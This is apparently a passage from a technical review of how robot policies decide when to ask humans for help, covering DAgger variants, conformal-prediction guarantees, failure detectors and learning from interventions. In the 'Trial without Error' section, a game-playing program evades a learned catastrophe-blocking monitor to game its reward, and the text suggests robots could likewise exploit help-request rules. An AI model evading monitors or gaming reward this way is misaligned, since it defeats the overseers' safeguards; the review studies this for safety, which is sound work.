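The thresholds in these methods apply to scores that may have little to do with an expert's reasons for stepping in. Cai and colleagues' Adaptive Intervention Mechanism (AIM) tries to learn those reasons. After a person or program has supervised the first two runs, AIM trains a network to give a score of −1 to the expert's actions and +1 to any action by the robot's policy that differs from them by more than a set amount. A second part of the training carries high scores back to earlier steps, so that the robot can ask for help before it makes a mistake. Without this part, the success rate in a driving simulator fell from 82% to 57%. As the policy improves, fewer of its actions score +1, so the robot asks for help less often.

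Cai and colleagues gave each method a budget of 2,000 expert steps in the driving simulator. AIM reached 82% success, close to the expert's own 84%, while ThriftyDAgger reached 58% and EnsembleDAgger 60%. The expert was in control for 24% of AIM's steps and 21% of ThriftyDAgger's, so AIM learned to drive better from the same amount of help but did not ask for it less often. In a maze-like grid of four rooms, AIM succeeded 63% of the time with about 400 expert steps, while ThriftyDAgger succeeded 42% of the time with 2,000. The experts in both tests were trained networks, which respond immediately and without fatigue. Jiang and colleagues apply reinforcement learning to past interventions to learn when help is useful, rather than which action the expert would choose.

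In Luijkx and colleagues' ASkDAgger, the robot shows its plan when it asks for help by marking on a camera image where it intends to pick something up and where it will put it down. The teacher can approve the plan, correct it, or point out that it would be right for a different command, in which case the plan becomes a training example for that command.

This reveals needless requests, because when the teacher approves a plan, the robot didn't need to ask. In its robot tests, ASkDAgger also asks at random on a fifth of decisions, regardless of uncertainty, which reveals some of the faulty plans that the robot was sure about. Plaut and colleagues' algorithm also makes random requests.

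ASkDAgger uses these verdicts to adjust its threshold to a target for sensitivity, the share of faulty plans on which the robot asks. If the target is 90%, the threshold needs to catch only 87.5%, because the random requests catch a fifth of the rest (0.875 + 0.2 × 0.125 = 0.9). For plans that nobody checked, the algorithm estimates the outcome from a fitted curve that relates uncertainty to failure. If the robot is confident about a new kind of plan that often fails, the curve will be wrong until random requests have found enough of these failures. With a 90% target, the robot still carries out one faulty plan in ten without asking.

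ASkDAgger kept close to its targets when classifying handwritten digits, in four simulated table-top tasks, and on a real arm inserting bolts into a model engine. Luijkx and colleagues also demonstrated it on a walking robot that sorted rubbish. In the table-top tasks, it performed at least as well as SafeDAgger and ThriftyDAgger, with markedly fewer full corrections from the teacher. It mainly reduced the teacher's work per request, since approving a plan takes less effort than making a new one. The method suits robots that make a few large decisions and can wait for an answer, but not policies that issue motor commands many times a second.

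### Request rules for vision-language-action models

Since about 2023, many robot policies have been vision-language-action models, which are large neural networks that take in camera images and a written instruction and output movements. Developers train them on data from many tasks and often many robots. These models still fail in new settings, and researchers have proposed several signals for deciding when a robot should ask for human help.

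Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, return to SafeDAgger's idea. They freeze the model and train a small network on its internal signals to predict how far its next action will be from the expert's. They tested this on four groups of simulated arm tasks, with a separately trained policy as the expert. For one of three models, the results were:

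| When the robot asks | Share of decisions with a request | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 62.8% |
| At random | 49.0% | 65.5% |
| Image differs from stored examples | 59.6% | 68.1% |
| Model's own action probabilities are spread out | 59.1% | 70.2% |
| Predicted difference from the expert is large | 49.0% | 72.0% |

With the learned prediction, the robot made about a sixth fewer requests than with the two other uncertainty signals, and completed more tasks. Random requests at the same rate helped much less, so when the robot asks matters. But it asked for help on half its decisions and still failed more than a quarter of the tasks. It completed only 43% of the longest tasks, despite asking on 66% of decisions. Some of those failures may be due to the expert, which was also a learned policy.

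*TimelyDAgger* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) monitors the signals that pass from the part of the model that interprets images and text to the part that generates movement. The method finds the main patterns in these signals during successful demonstrations, and the robot asks for help when too much of the current signal does not fit them. The method adjusts the threshold for asking after each intervention. It lowers the threshold if the expert starts by undoing the robot's last movement, because the request came too late, and raises it if the policy would have done the same as the expert.

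Zhao and colleagues tested 15 combinations of model and simulated task, and TimelyDAgger produced the best retrained policy in 13. Every method received the same number of expert actions, so the results measure how much the robot learned from each action, not how many requests the rule avoided. On a drawer task, training on takeovers at the very start led to 42% success, compared with 78% for the same number of expert actions from takeovers at step 80. A later request can be better for learning because the expert does not spend time on steps the robot has already mastered, but an earlier request may be safer. Zhao and colleagues also report an advantage on a real cable-insertion task, but this evidence is weak because it comes from selected sequences of 30 trials.

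Some request rules for these models don't estimate uncertainty. The robot in *Assistron* (2026) asks for help when it moves from reaching towards an object to handling it, because precision matters most there. *AutoIntervene* (2026) uses separate tests for requesting help and returning control to the robot. The robot asks for help when the training data for the current phase of the task doesn't support its situation, and regains control when any part of the training data does. ConformalDAgger, another descendant of DAgger, sets its threshold with conformal prediction.

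### When novelty and risk are wrong together

Two scores that each miss 10% of the cases in which a robot needs help will together miss only 1% if their errors are independent, but still 10% if they miss the same cases. The errors in ThriftyDAgger's scores are unlikely to be independent, because the networks used to compute them learn from largely the same data as the policy.

Suppose the container stands on the left of the camera image in every demonstration, as it might have for Pathak and Krishna's classifier. All five policy networks can then learn to reach left. If someone later moves the camera, the networks may all produce the same wrong movement, so the novelty score stays low. The risk network may also have learned that reaching left leads to success. Hoque and colleagues acknowledge that the risk score is reliable only near the situations it was trained on, and they use the novelty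 score to detect other situations. If the novelty score misses one, the robot relies on a risk estimate that has no basis there.

In a driving-simulator example from Cai and colleagues, a car ahead suddenly turned right and the expert stepped in, but the spread of the ensemble's outputs gave no warning of the safety violation that followed. At another point, the spread triggered a request for help on a bend the policy could handle. AIM avoided both errors, but it also learns from a limited set of expert corrections and has to extrapolate beyond them.

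Larger models have not removed the problem. *RESETTLE* (2026) measures how much a vision-language-action model's proposed actions disagree under six kinds of change, including new camera angles, lighting and wording. Depending on the change, disagreement raised an alarm in 78–100% of failed runs and 9–43% of successful ones. RESETTLE uses the alarm to start an automatic correction, but a robot that used it to call a person would miss up to 22% of failures and interrupt up to 43% of successful runs. Zhao and colleagues compared six signals and found that all of them did badly on one combination of model and task. On their scale, 100% means that every failed run scores higher than every successful one, and the best signal reached 61%. The same signal reached 96% on the same task with a different model. Part of the gap may reflect how often each model failed, because the measure depends on that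 too.

Ensembles are the oldest remedy, and they help: without its ensemble-based novelty score, ThriftyDAgger's successes fell from 73 to 49. But resampling the same demonstrations adds no new situations. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) makes small changes to copies of one pretrained model and measures how much their actions differ. This method needs no examples of failure, but all the copies share the original model's errors. Combining different kinds of signal seems more promising. In *VLA-FAIL* (2026), one signal worked well when the robot moved jerkily and the other when it repeated an action endlessly or fell back on default movements, but only the combination was reliable across tasks.

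Another remedy is to train the rule that decides when to ask for help on separate data, particularly on failures. Liu and colleagues gave their model misleading examples, such as demonstrations of the wrong task, so that the network predicting its errors would have more errors to learn from. They also prove an upper limit on the robot's failure rate, but the limit rises with that network's prediction error, which nobody can measure in situations that have not yet occurred. Recorded failures may also not include those that a new setting causes, and they are expensive and sometimes dangerous to collect.

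*Reward-DAgger* (Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2026) provides the best evidence for wider pretraining. A separate model, pretrained on many robot tasks, estimates from camera images how much of the task is complete. The robot asks for help when this estimate drops sharply or stops rising, so the rule does not use the policy's internal signals. The paper scores the rule on four simulated tasks by averaging the share of failed runs that raised an alarm and the share of successful runs that did not. At its best setting, the rule scored at least 96% on every task, higher than any of the five rival methods.

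Li and colleagues then used one fixed setting on a real arm, with people providing the help. They scored each method by its success rate with help, divided by one plus the share of episodes in which the robot asked. Reward-DAgger scored highest in 9 of 12 comparisons with ThriftyDAgger and Diff-DAgger, which uses the policy's training error to decide when to ask. The other two methods often asked during runs that were going well, especially early in training, while Reward-DAgger rarely did.

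Only one of the four real tasks, taking a towel and a screwdriver out of a basket, did not closely resemble examples in the progress model's training data. Success without help on that task rose from 75% to 90% after two rounds of training, compared with 80% for both rival methods. Each figure comes from 20 attempts, so the lead is only two successes. This is encouraging but limited support for the idea that a widely trained monitor can recognise trouble in unfamiliar tasks.

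Reward-DAgger detects problems independently of the policy, but it asks for help late because progress must first fall or stall. A robot may repeat a failed grasp for several seconds before it asks. Li and colleagues say that this limits the method's use where risks are high or failures are hard to reverse. For example, if the robot drops a glass, the fall in progress triggers a request for help only after the glass has broken.

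## Requests with a statistical guarantee

ThriftyDAgger sets its thresholds from a budget, which controls how often the robot asks for help but not how often it fails. With conformal prediction, the designer instead chooses an error rate, such as 10%, and uses held-out examples to set a threshold that keeps the average error rate at or below it. The guarantee holds whichever model produces the scores, even a badly calibrated one, but poor scores make the robot ask for help more often.

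*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to robots that plan with a language model. The system, KnowNo, handles instructions such as "place the bowl in the microwave" when the counter holds a plastic bowl and a metal one. A robot that confidently picks the metal bowl could start a fire.

### How KnowNo sets its threshold

The language model receives a text description of the scene together with the instruction. KnowNo then works as follows:

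1. The model writes four possible next steps, A to D, and the software adds option E, "an option not listed here".
2. The model reads the list and chooses a letter. KnowNo records the probability the model gives to each one.
3. KnowNo keeps every option whose probability reaches the threshold.
4. If exactly one option is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person, who picks the right option or stops the robot if the right one is missing.

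The letters are there because a language model tends to give long sentences lower probabilities than short ones, regardless of which plan is better.

The threshold comes from a calibration set, a collection of situations in which the right option is known. Each situation's score is 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the right option, so a high score means that this probability was low.

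Suppose there are 99 calibration examples and the designer accepts a 10% error rate. If a new situation comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the scores are put in order. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, which means that it is no higher than the 90th smallest calibration score. For N examples and an error rate of ε, the position to look up is

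> (N + 1) × (1 − ε), rounded up.

If the 90th smallest score is 0.72, the right option will have a probability of at least 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 in 90% of new situations. KnowNo therefore keeps all options at 0.28 or above. If the options have probabilities of 0.55, 0.31 and 0.14, it keeps two and the robot asks. If they have probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, it keeps only one and the robot acts. The robot also asks if no option reaches 0.28. In the microwave example, the plastic bowl had a probability of 0.44 and the metal one 0.41. Both were above the threshold of 0.21, so the robot asked which bowl to use.

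The 90% guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over new situations, but a designer has only one calibration set. About 6% of sets with 99 examples would produce a threshold that keeps the right option less than 85% of the time. Ren and colleagues use 400 examples and a stricter threshold, so that they can be 99% confident that the threshold from their one set meets the target. For a target of 85%, this means calibrating for about 89%.

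### Plans with several steps

If each step of a three-step plan had a 10% error rate and the errors were independent, the whole plan would be right only 73% of the time. The steps also depend on one another, because what the robot does now affects what it will see next, so the argument about 100 equally likely places does not apply to them.

KnowNo solves both problems by calibrating on whole plans, scoring each by its weakest step. If the model gave the right options probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.35, the plan's score is 0.35. KnowNo finds a threshold from these scores and applies it at every step. If the right option at the weakest step meets the threshold, the right options at all the other steps do too, so the error rate applies to the whole plan. A longer plan has more chances to contain a weak step, which lowers the threshold and makes the robot ask more questions.

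### KnowNo in simulation and on real robots

In simulation, a robot arm moved blocks and bowls around a table, following vague instructions such as "a few blocks" or "next to the green bowl". Ren and colleagues set a target success rate of 85% and ran 200 trials of each method in each of three settings. Overall, KnowNo's success rates were the closest to the target. The main alternative, Simple Set, treats the model's probabilities as accurate and adds options, most likely first, until their total probability passes a chosen level. In the more ambiguous settings, KnowNo needed up to 24% less help than Simple Set for the same success rate. Asking the model directly whether it was certain also worked well at some success levels, but did not let the designer choose the error rate.

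Ren and colleagues then tested two real robots. One sorted toy food according to a person's tastes, which the instructions only partly described, and the other moved and threw away objects in an office kitchen. The targets were 75% for the first and 85% for the second.

| Task | Method | Right plan | Task completed | Requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
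| | Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| | No help | 41% | 38% | none |
| Kitchen | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| | Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| | No help | 62% | 51% | none |

Ren and colleagues tuned Simple Set to match KnowNo's planning success so that the two methods' numbers of requests could be compared. KnowNo met both targets for choosing the right plan. In the kitchen, however, it completed only 76% of tasks, because the guarantee doesn't cover the movements that carry out a plan. The robots also didn't become very independent; the food-sorting robot asked at least one question in 92% of trials.

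A test without a robot ran KnowNo with a weaker language model, GPT-3.5, which favoured options D and E over A and B. Pathak and Krishna found a similar bias in vision-language models. KnowNo still chose the right plan 87% of the time, but it asked for help on 86% of tasks, compared with 67% with the better model. *Introspective Planning* tries to make the model's uncertainty better match the ambiguity of the task by giving it a collection of reasoning examples.

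### What the guarantee covers

The error rate applies to all situations, including those in which the robot asks for help. Suppose a robot with a 10% error rate asks for help in 80 situations out of 100 and acts alone in the other 20. All ten permitted errors could fall among those 20, making the robot wrong half the time when it acts alone.

The errors can also be concentrated in the most dangerous tasks. If 5% of tasks involve a hazard such as metal in a microwave, the robot could get every one of them wrong and still keep its overall error rate below 10%.

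The guarantee holds only for new situations drawn the same way as the calibration set, so it does not extend to a kitchen with different appliances and users. Ren and colleagues also assume that the text describes the scene correctly, that the robot can carry out the chosen step, and that the person answers truthfully and correctly. The list must also contain a correct option, though option E lets the person supply one. If people answered one request in 20 wrongly, a robot that asked for help on 67% of tasks could fail on about three more tasks per hundred.

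Very low error rates require very large calibration sets. With 99 examples and a 1% error rate, the formula sets the threshold at the 99th smallest score, which is the largest. A 0.5% error rate would require a 100th score, which does not exist. The guarantee then holds only if the threshold lets every option through, so the robot always asks. An error rate of ε therefore needs at least 1/ε − 1 examples, and a rate of one in a million needs at least 999,999. A team that labelled one situation a minute, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would need more than eight years to collect them. To be 99% confident that the guarantee holds for its particular calibration set, the team would need about 4.6 million examples. The robot's surroundings would also have to stay the same throughout, which is unlikely.

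### Adjusting the threshold during operation

Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, drop the assumption that new situations resemble the calibration set. In their method, ConformalDAgger, the robot puts a range around each action its policy proposes and adjusts the width of this range as it works. Whenever the expert shows what they would have done, the algorithm checks whether their action fell inside the range:

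> new width = old width + step size × (miss − target miss rate) / chance of feedback

Here "miss" is 1 if the expert's action fell outside the range and 0 if it fell inside. Suppose the target is 10%, the step size is 1 mm and the expert gives feedback every time. A miss then widens the range by 0.9 mm, and a hit narrows it by 0.1 mm. These changes balance only if one action in ten falls outside, so over a long run the miss rate approaches 10%, whatever situations the robot encounters. When the expert gives no feedback, the width stays the same. Dividing by the chance of feedback makes up for the missing observations, so if the expert responds a fifth of the time, each response changes the width five times as much.

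A wide range means the robot has recently been bad at predicting the expert, and the robot asks for help when the width passes a limit. Zhao and colleagues set this limit by hand so the robot would ask few questions at the start. The guarantee therefore applies to the ranges and does not limit the number of missed requests or failures. It also holds only over the long run, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that real deployments end. A robot could be wrong ten times in a row just after a change, then right for the next 90 steps, and still meet its 10% target.

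In the main simulated experiment, a robot arm carried a cup to the place where the expert wanted it. The expert gave unrequested feedback on 20% of steps and changed the preferred destination at the fifth episode. The share of steps with expert feedback then rose immediately from about 20% to about 60% with ConformalDAgger, but stayed near 30% with EnsembleDAgger. ConformalDAgger's miss rate peaked at 40% and settled at 20%, while EnsembleDAgger's peaked at 100% and settled at 40%. The policy retrained with ConformalDAgger also followed the expert's new preference more closely.

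When the expert moved the destination in three stages, ConformalDAgger obtained more feedback than EnsembleDAgger at the second stage but a similar amount at the first and third. It had no clear advantage over EnsembleDAgger when the expert stayed the same and the robot's starting position changed. The result for starting positions matters more for safety, because a robot in a critical system has to recognise changes in its surroundings as well as in a person's wishes.

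A real robot arm learned from 50 demonstrations to wipe a line off a whiteboard with straight strokes. The expert then switched to a zigzag. With ConformalDAgger, the robot asked for much more help after the switch, and after retraining it made a clearer zigzag than with EnsembleDAgger or SafeDAgger. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the robot asked for too little help with those two methods because the demonstrations varied little while the sponge was on the board, which kept the methods' uncertainty low.

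The robot could detect the change only because it received feedback it had not asked for. On the whiteboard task, the software called on the expert at random with a probability of 20%, similar to ASkDAgger's random requests.

### Failure detectors for learned policies

KnowNo chooses between whole steps of a plan, but a policy that issues motor commands many times a second has no short list of options to choose from. Several research groups instead use a monitor that scores the policy's behaviour as it runs. When the score crosses a threshold set by conformal prediction, the monitor raises an alarm, and the robot can stop or ask for help.

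Developers usually calibrate these thresholds on successful runs, as in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026). The guarantee then limits how many successful runs trigger false alarms and needless requests for help, but it does not limit how many failures the detector misses. A detector that never raised an alarm would satisfy the guarantee, so only experiments can show how many failures a detector catches.

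Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, trained a detector called FAIL-Detect only on successful runs, so every failure in their tests was new to it. In its best version, a neural network learns to turn the robot's observations from successful runs into random noise centred on zero. The detector scores each new observation by its squared distance from zero, which tends to be large when the observation is unfamiliar. The alarm threshold varies over time, because a score that is normal while the robot folds a towel may be abnormal while it reaches for one. Xu and colleagues calibrated the threshold for a false-alarm rate of 5%.

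They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged. Guessing gives 50%. With the best scoring method for each test, balanced accuracy averaged about 76% on simulated tasks and 74% on a real two-armed robot. If the false-alarm rate had been exactly 5%, a balanced accuracy of 76% would mean the detector caught only 57% of failures. These averages also somewhat overstate the accuracy a developer could expect, since a developer has to choose a scoring method before knowing which will do best.

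The alarms usually came before a successful run would have ended, partly because the threshold varied over time. In a task where the robot put a square nut on a rod, successful runs took 151 steps on average. An older method with a constant threshold took an average of 352 steps to raise an alarm, which is too late to be useful. The time-varying threshold cut this to 119.

Xu and colleagues also changed the conditions before or during the runs. In simulation, the thresholds worked almost as well after the camera was raised by 10 cm. On the real robot, they either crumpled the towel and put a spatula beside it or replaced a white towel with a green one. Most scoring methods then became less accurate with thresholds from the familiar setting. Some raised an alarm on nearly every run, including the successful ones, so a robot that asked for help at each alarm would rarely work alone.

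New thresholds from successful runs in the changed setting reduced the false alarms. But someone has to collect these runs, and there were few of them. Xu and colleagues used some of their calibration runs to find the average score over time and the rest to set the width of the band above it. In the tests on the real robot, the second group had between 12 and 23 runs. The formula for KnowNo's threshold requires at least 19 runs for a 5% rate, so in most of these tests the calibration set was too small to support the stated guarantee. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), a newer detector, also omits the correction for small samples, so it treats its error rate as approximate.

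### Detectors on unfamiliar tasks

A vision-language-action model may receive an instruction that nobody tested, so an unfamiliar task should not by itself count as a failure. *SAFE* (2025) trains a detector on the model's internal signals from successful and failed runs of several tasks, and tests it on tasks left out of training. The main measure is the chance that the detector scores a failed run higher than a successful one, where 50% is no better than guessing.

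In simulation, the two versions of the detector averaged 81–82% on familiar tasks and 77–78% on new ones. On a real arm with 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer and unfolding a cloth, the better version scored 87% on familiar tasks and 64% on new ones. The drop may have been smaller in simulation because many failures on new tasks resembled those on familiar ones. One model's arm often moved erratically and another's often froze, whatever the task. *SAFE* suggests that failures on the real robot had less in common, which made them harder to recognise.

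The false-alarm guarantee also weakened on new tasks. With thresholds calibrated on familiar tasks, the detector stayed close to the promised rate on two of five benchmarks and exceeded it on the other three. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists reasons why such guarantees do not strictly hold in use: successive measurements from a robot are correlated, operators change their behaviour, hardware wears out and sensors drift.

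*SAFE* measured its detector's warning time against a person who watched videos of the failed runs and marked when they would have taken over. The detector often raised its alarm earlier than the person did. For one model, it flagged 40% of failures after the first step, when the robot had done almost nothing, so it may have been recognising a difficult starting position more than a developing fault. An early alarm can still be useful, but warning times need to be judged alongside the false-alarm rate. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) points out that a detector would achieve an excellent detection time by raising an alarm immediately on every run, including the successful ones.

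In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) prepared the same kind of detector for changed conditions by adding clutter and reworded instructions to some of the training and calibration runs. They then tested it under stronger changes, including new objects and different lighting. Their F1 score combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that were correct, averaged over a wide range of thresholds. With one model on a real robot, using these runs raised the score from 0.41 to 0.54. But most of that model's runs failed, so a detector that always raised an alarm would have scored 0.73. With a second model, the score rose from 0.75 to 0.81, slightly above the 0.77 for constant alarms. Rajaprakash and colleagues say their method does not restore the formal guarantee and may still fail under changes unlike those they added.

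Longer tasks are harder. *Foresight* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to predict how the scene should change after the robot's next actions, and trains a detector on these predictions with examples of success and failure. It compares the detector's balanced accuracy with that of earlier detectors on three sets of simulated tasks.

| Average length of a successful run | FAIL-Detect | SAFE | Foresight |
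|---|---|---|---|
| 253 steps | 82% | 88% | 94% |
| 1,484 steps | 50% | 74% | 80% |
| 8,557 steps | 52% | 64% | 78% |

FAIL-Detect was no better than guessing on the two longer sets, which it was not designed for. Foresight did best throughout, but Zhang and colleagues chose the false-alarm setting that gave each detector its highest accuracy. That setting was 20% for Foresight on the longest tasks. If the actual false-alarm rate matched it, Foresight interrupted one successful run in five and still missed about a quarter of the failures. The training and test runs also came from the same tasks and the same policy, so these figures mostly measure how well Foresight recognises familiar kinds of failure.

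When Zhang and colleagues trained the detector on one policy's real-robot runs and tested it on another's, balanced accuracy ranged from 52% to 82%. The worst result came from a detector trained on a policy that rarely recovered from mistakes and tested on one that often did. If the robot missed the first toy, picked up the second and then went back for the first, the detector could classify this recovery as a failure. The same problem could arise when a robot retrains on its supervisor's corrections and learns to recover from its mistakes. A detector calibrated on the old policy may then raise false alarms about the new one, so developers would need to check the calibration after each round of training.

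## Robots that learn from interventions and need fewer of them

DAgger and its descendants learn from a supervisor's corrections during a training period. A robot can also keep learning from corrections after deployment, so its supervisor should have less to do over time.

### From a takeover to a new policy

Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, built a system called Sirius around this idea. It starts with a policy trained on 30 to 80 demonstrations and then works in rounds:

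1. The robot works while a person watches and takes over when they see or expect trouble. The software logs every camera image and action, and who was in control.
2. The software marks the 15 robot actions before each takeover as probable mistakes. They last about two seconds, which was the operator's average reaction time.
3. The software trains a new policy on all the data so far, giving some kinds of data more weight than others.
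4. The new policy replaces the old one on the robot, and the next round begins.

Corrections are a small part of the data, so Sirius raises their share to half. Probable mistakes get a weight of zero, and the share of demonstrations stays the same. The weight of each example is

> intended share of its kind / actual share of its kind.

Suppose the data consist of 20% demonstrations, 10% corrections, 5% probable mistakes and 65% other robot actions. Each correction has a weight of 50/10 = 5, and each other robot action has a weight of 30/65 ≈ 0.46.

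Liu and colleagues tested Sirius on two simulated tasks and two real ones, which were fitting gears onto shafts and packing coffee pods. On the real tasks, they report a 27% improvement over earlier methods in how often the robot succeeded without help, based on 32 attempts per method. The human's share of the actions fell over three rounds. Each task had only one operator, who had to watch the robot constantly.

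The weighting depends on the operator noticing mistakes. If the robot scratches a gear and nobody takes over, the data includes the actions that caused the scratch as ordinary robot work, and the next policy learns to imitate them.

### Learning from outcomes as well as corrections

A policy that only imitates has no direct way to become faster or more reliable than the people it learns from. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduces HIL-SERL, which combines human corrections with trial and error. A classifier trained on about 1,200 labelled examples recognises success and supplies the reward. The robot starts with 20 to 30 demonstrations, then practises while an operator takes over whenever it gets stuck or heads for a state it can't recover from. Each training step draws half its data from demonstrations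 and corrections, and half from the record of the robot's practice.

The table compares HIL-SERL with HG-DAgger, which imitates the corrections, after the same number of practice runs. Each success rate comes from 100 attempts.

| Task | Hours of training | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping a cable | 1.25 | 95% | 100% |
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 | 29% | 100% |
| Fitting a car dashboard panel with two arms | 2 | 41% | 100% |
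| Fitting a timing belt with two arms | 6 | 2% | 100% |

Corrections were essential for some tasks. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, the robot inserted the memory card in 48% of attempts and never fitted the dashboard panel.

During training, the robot's movements converged on a narrow funnel of positions leading to the goal. This made the robot reliable inside the funnel but gave it less practice outside it. Luo and colleagues also moved the motherboard during insertion and forced the grippers open, and the robot recovered. They present these tests as examples and give no success rates. *ReF-HIL* (2026) develops the approach further and compares it with HIL-SERL and HG-DAgger on five real tasks, including precision assembly and handling soft objects.

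In *π\*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at the company Physical Intelligence trained a large vision-language-action model on its own attempts and on human corrections. A second network estimates how many steps remain in the task. If the estimate falls from 400 to 320 over 50 steps, the robot has made 80 steps' worth of progress in 50 steps and scores +30. If it falls only to 380, the score is −30. The software labels an action positive if its score is above a threshold for the task and negative otherwise, except that it labels every human correction positive. The policy can therefore learn from bad actions too. When the robot is deployed, the policy receives the positive label as part of its instructions.

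The robots made espresso, folded laundry and assembled cardboard boxes for a factory. On espresso and the more varied laundry, this training more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The robots succeeded more than 90% of the time on every task except the varied laundry. One robot made espresso for 13 hours, and another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption.

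Two rounds of 300 attempts without corrections also raised output per hour on T-shirts and shorts by 50%. Amin and colleagues explain that corrections mainly fix large mistakes, because even experts intervene inconsistently and cannot easily improve details such as speed.

Robots can also share what they learn. *Learning While Deploying* (2026) trains one policy on attempts and corrections from 16 two-armed robots. The policy averaged a 95% success rate on eight real tasks, including restocking groceries. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) uses up to 96 robots and no new expert corrections.

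### Practising with fewer resets

A robot that practises on its own still needs somebody to put things back when it knocks an object off the table. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) trained two policies together, one to do the task and one to undo it. Before each action, the software checks the undoing policy's estimate of how well the robot could still return to the start. If the estimate is too low, the software blocks the action and the undoing policy takes control. The robot needs a person only when repeated attempts to return have failed.

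In simulation, a robot arm learned to push a puck with half the usual number of manual resets, and a running robot learned to stay on a cliff with about a tenth of the usual number. But Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that the robot cannot learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has been in that state or a similar one. Their method also treats all resets as equally bad, whether the robot has broken a wine glass or pushed a block out of reach.

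Xie and colleagues' PAINT method trains a classifier to recognise states from which the robot cannot recover without help. A person supplies the labels but needs to check very few states. Once the robot is stuck it stays stuck, so the person can find where that happened by checking the middle of the record, then the middle of the half that contains that point, and so on. A record of 100,000 steps takes about 17 checks.

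The robot asks for a reset when the classifier estimates less than a 50% chance that it can recover. On two simulated tasks it needed 80 and 124 resets, about one every 25,000 steps. This saves labour but prevents less harm than a reader might infer from so few resets, since the robot asks after the object has fallen. Xie and colleagues warn that if a new kind of irreversible state first appears late in training, the classifier may not recognise it, and the robot may continue for a long time without asking. They did not test PAINT on a real robot.

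### Imitating a person who blocks catastrophes

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tried to prevent irreversible mistakes from the start. For about four and a half hours, a person watched a program learn to play a video game, blocked every catastrophic action and substituted a safe one. A network called the Blocker then learned to imitate these decisions and checked all the program's later actions.

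For each game, the researchers chose a catastrophe that a last-moment change of action could prevent. In Pong, the program must not move its paddle too close to the bottom of the screen, and in Space Invaders it must not shoot its own defences. The Blocker prevented every catastrophe in both games. In Pong, it also worked with other programs, including one previously trained with rewards for causing the catastrophe.

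The Blocker was less successful in Road Runner, where the catastrophe was dying on the first level. Dying at the right moment let the program replay that level and collect more points than it could on the next. An early Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the program found another. It moved along the top edge of the screen, which presumably looked unlike the Blocker's training examples, and waited in the corner for the coyote to kill it. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels and retrained the Blocker. Deaths fell from 2 to 0.1 per 1,000 frames, compared with 5 per 1,000 without oversight. A robot that loses reward for every help request could similarly find gaps in the rule that determines when it asks.

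Saunders and colleagues also calculated how long a person would have to watch:

> time = seconds per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed for training

In Pong, collecting 120 examples of attempted catastrophes took about four and a half hours (0.8 seconds per observation × 166 observations per example × 120 examples). Once the program had learned to avoid most catastrophes, it attempted one only about once every 100,000 observations. Collecting 120 examples at that rate would take 110 days. As a robot improves, its supervisor sees fewer of the events that a safeguard needs to learn from.

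### What a falling intervention rate can mean

*ARMADA* (2025), a system that detects robots' failures automatically and shares control with people, cut the intervention rate by 23.3 percentage points after two rounds of retraining, compared with 8.8 points for Sirius. However, ARMADA needed more help than Sirius in the first round, so it had more room to improve. *RoboPrompt* (Zou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) lets people correct a robot by drawing on its camera image or giving a rough direction. After two or three rounds, the average number of interventions fell from 2.86 to 1.60 across three tasks with one policy, and from 2.60 to 0.47 across three policies on a task with bread and a toaster.

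Such a fall can have several causes. Suppose a robot gets into trouble on 100 of 1,000 tasks, and somebody steps in on 90 of them. Later the number of interventions halves:

| | At first | Robot improved | Work got easier | Trouble goes unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with trouble | 100 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Interventions | 90 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Trouble without an intervention | 10 | 5 | 5 | 55 |

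The intervention rate is the same in the last three columns. But when trouble goes unnoticed, the robot gets into trouble as often as it did at first, and the number of those tasks in which nobody steps in rises from 10 to 55.

Developers can tell whether a robot has improved or just had easier work by running the old and new policies on the same tasks without human help. Liu and colleagues tested their policies without help after every round, and Luo and colleagues and *ReF-HIL* also report such tests. These tests are good evidence that the robots improved at the tasks in the experiments. Success rates recorded while a person is helping are less informative. Luo and colleagues point out that frequent interventions probably made HG-DAgger look better during training than it was. In a workplace, where the mix of jobs changes, developers would also need to record how difficult the jobs were,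 or try the old policy on some of the new jobs.

Interventions can also become less frequent because the supervisor changes. Zou and colleagues had six first-time users correct the same policy that experienced users had corrected. Both groups made similar progress on the task, but the experienced users intervened less often because they could anticipate failures. Interventions could therefore fall over several weeks partly because the supervisor has had more practice. In HIL-SERL, the intervention rate fell to zero, but operators were deliberately giving less help as the robot improved. Liu and colleagues interpret fewer and shorter interventions as a sign of growing trust, but trust can increase faster than the robot's reliability.

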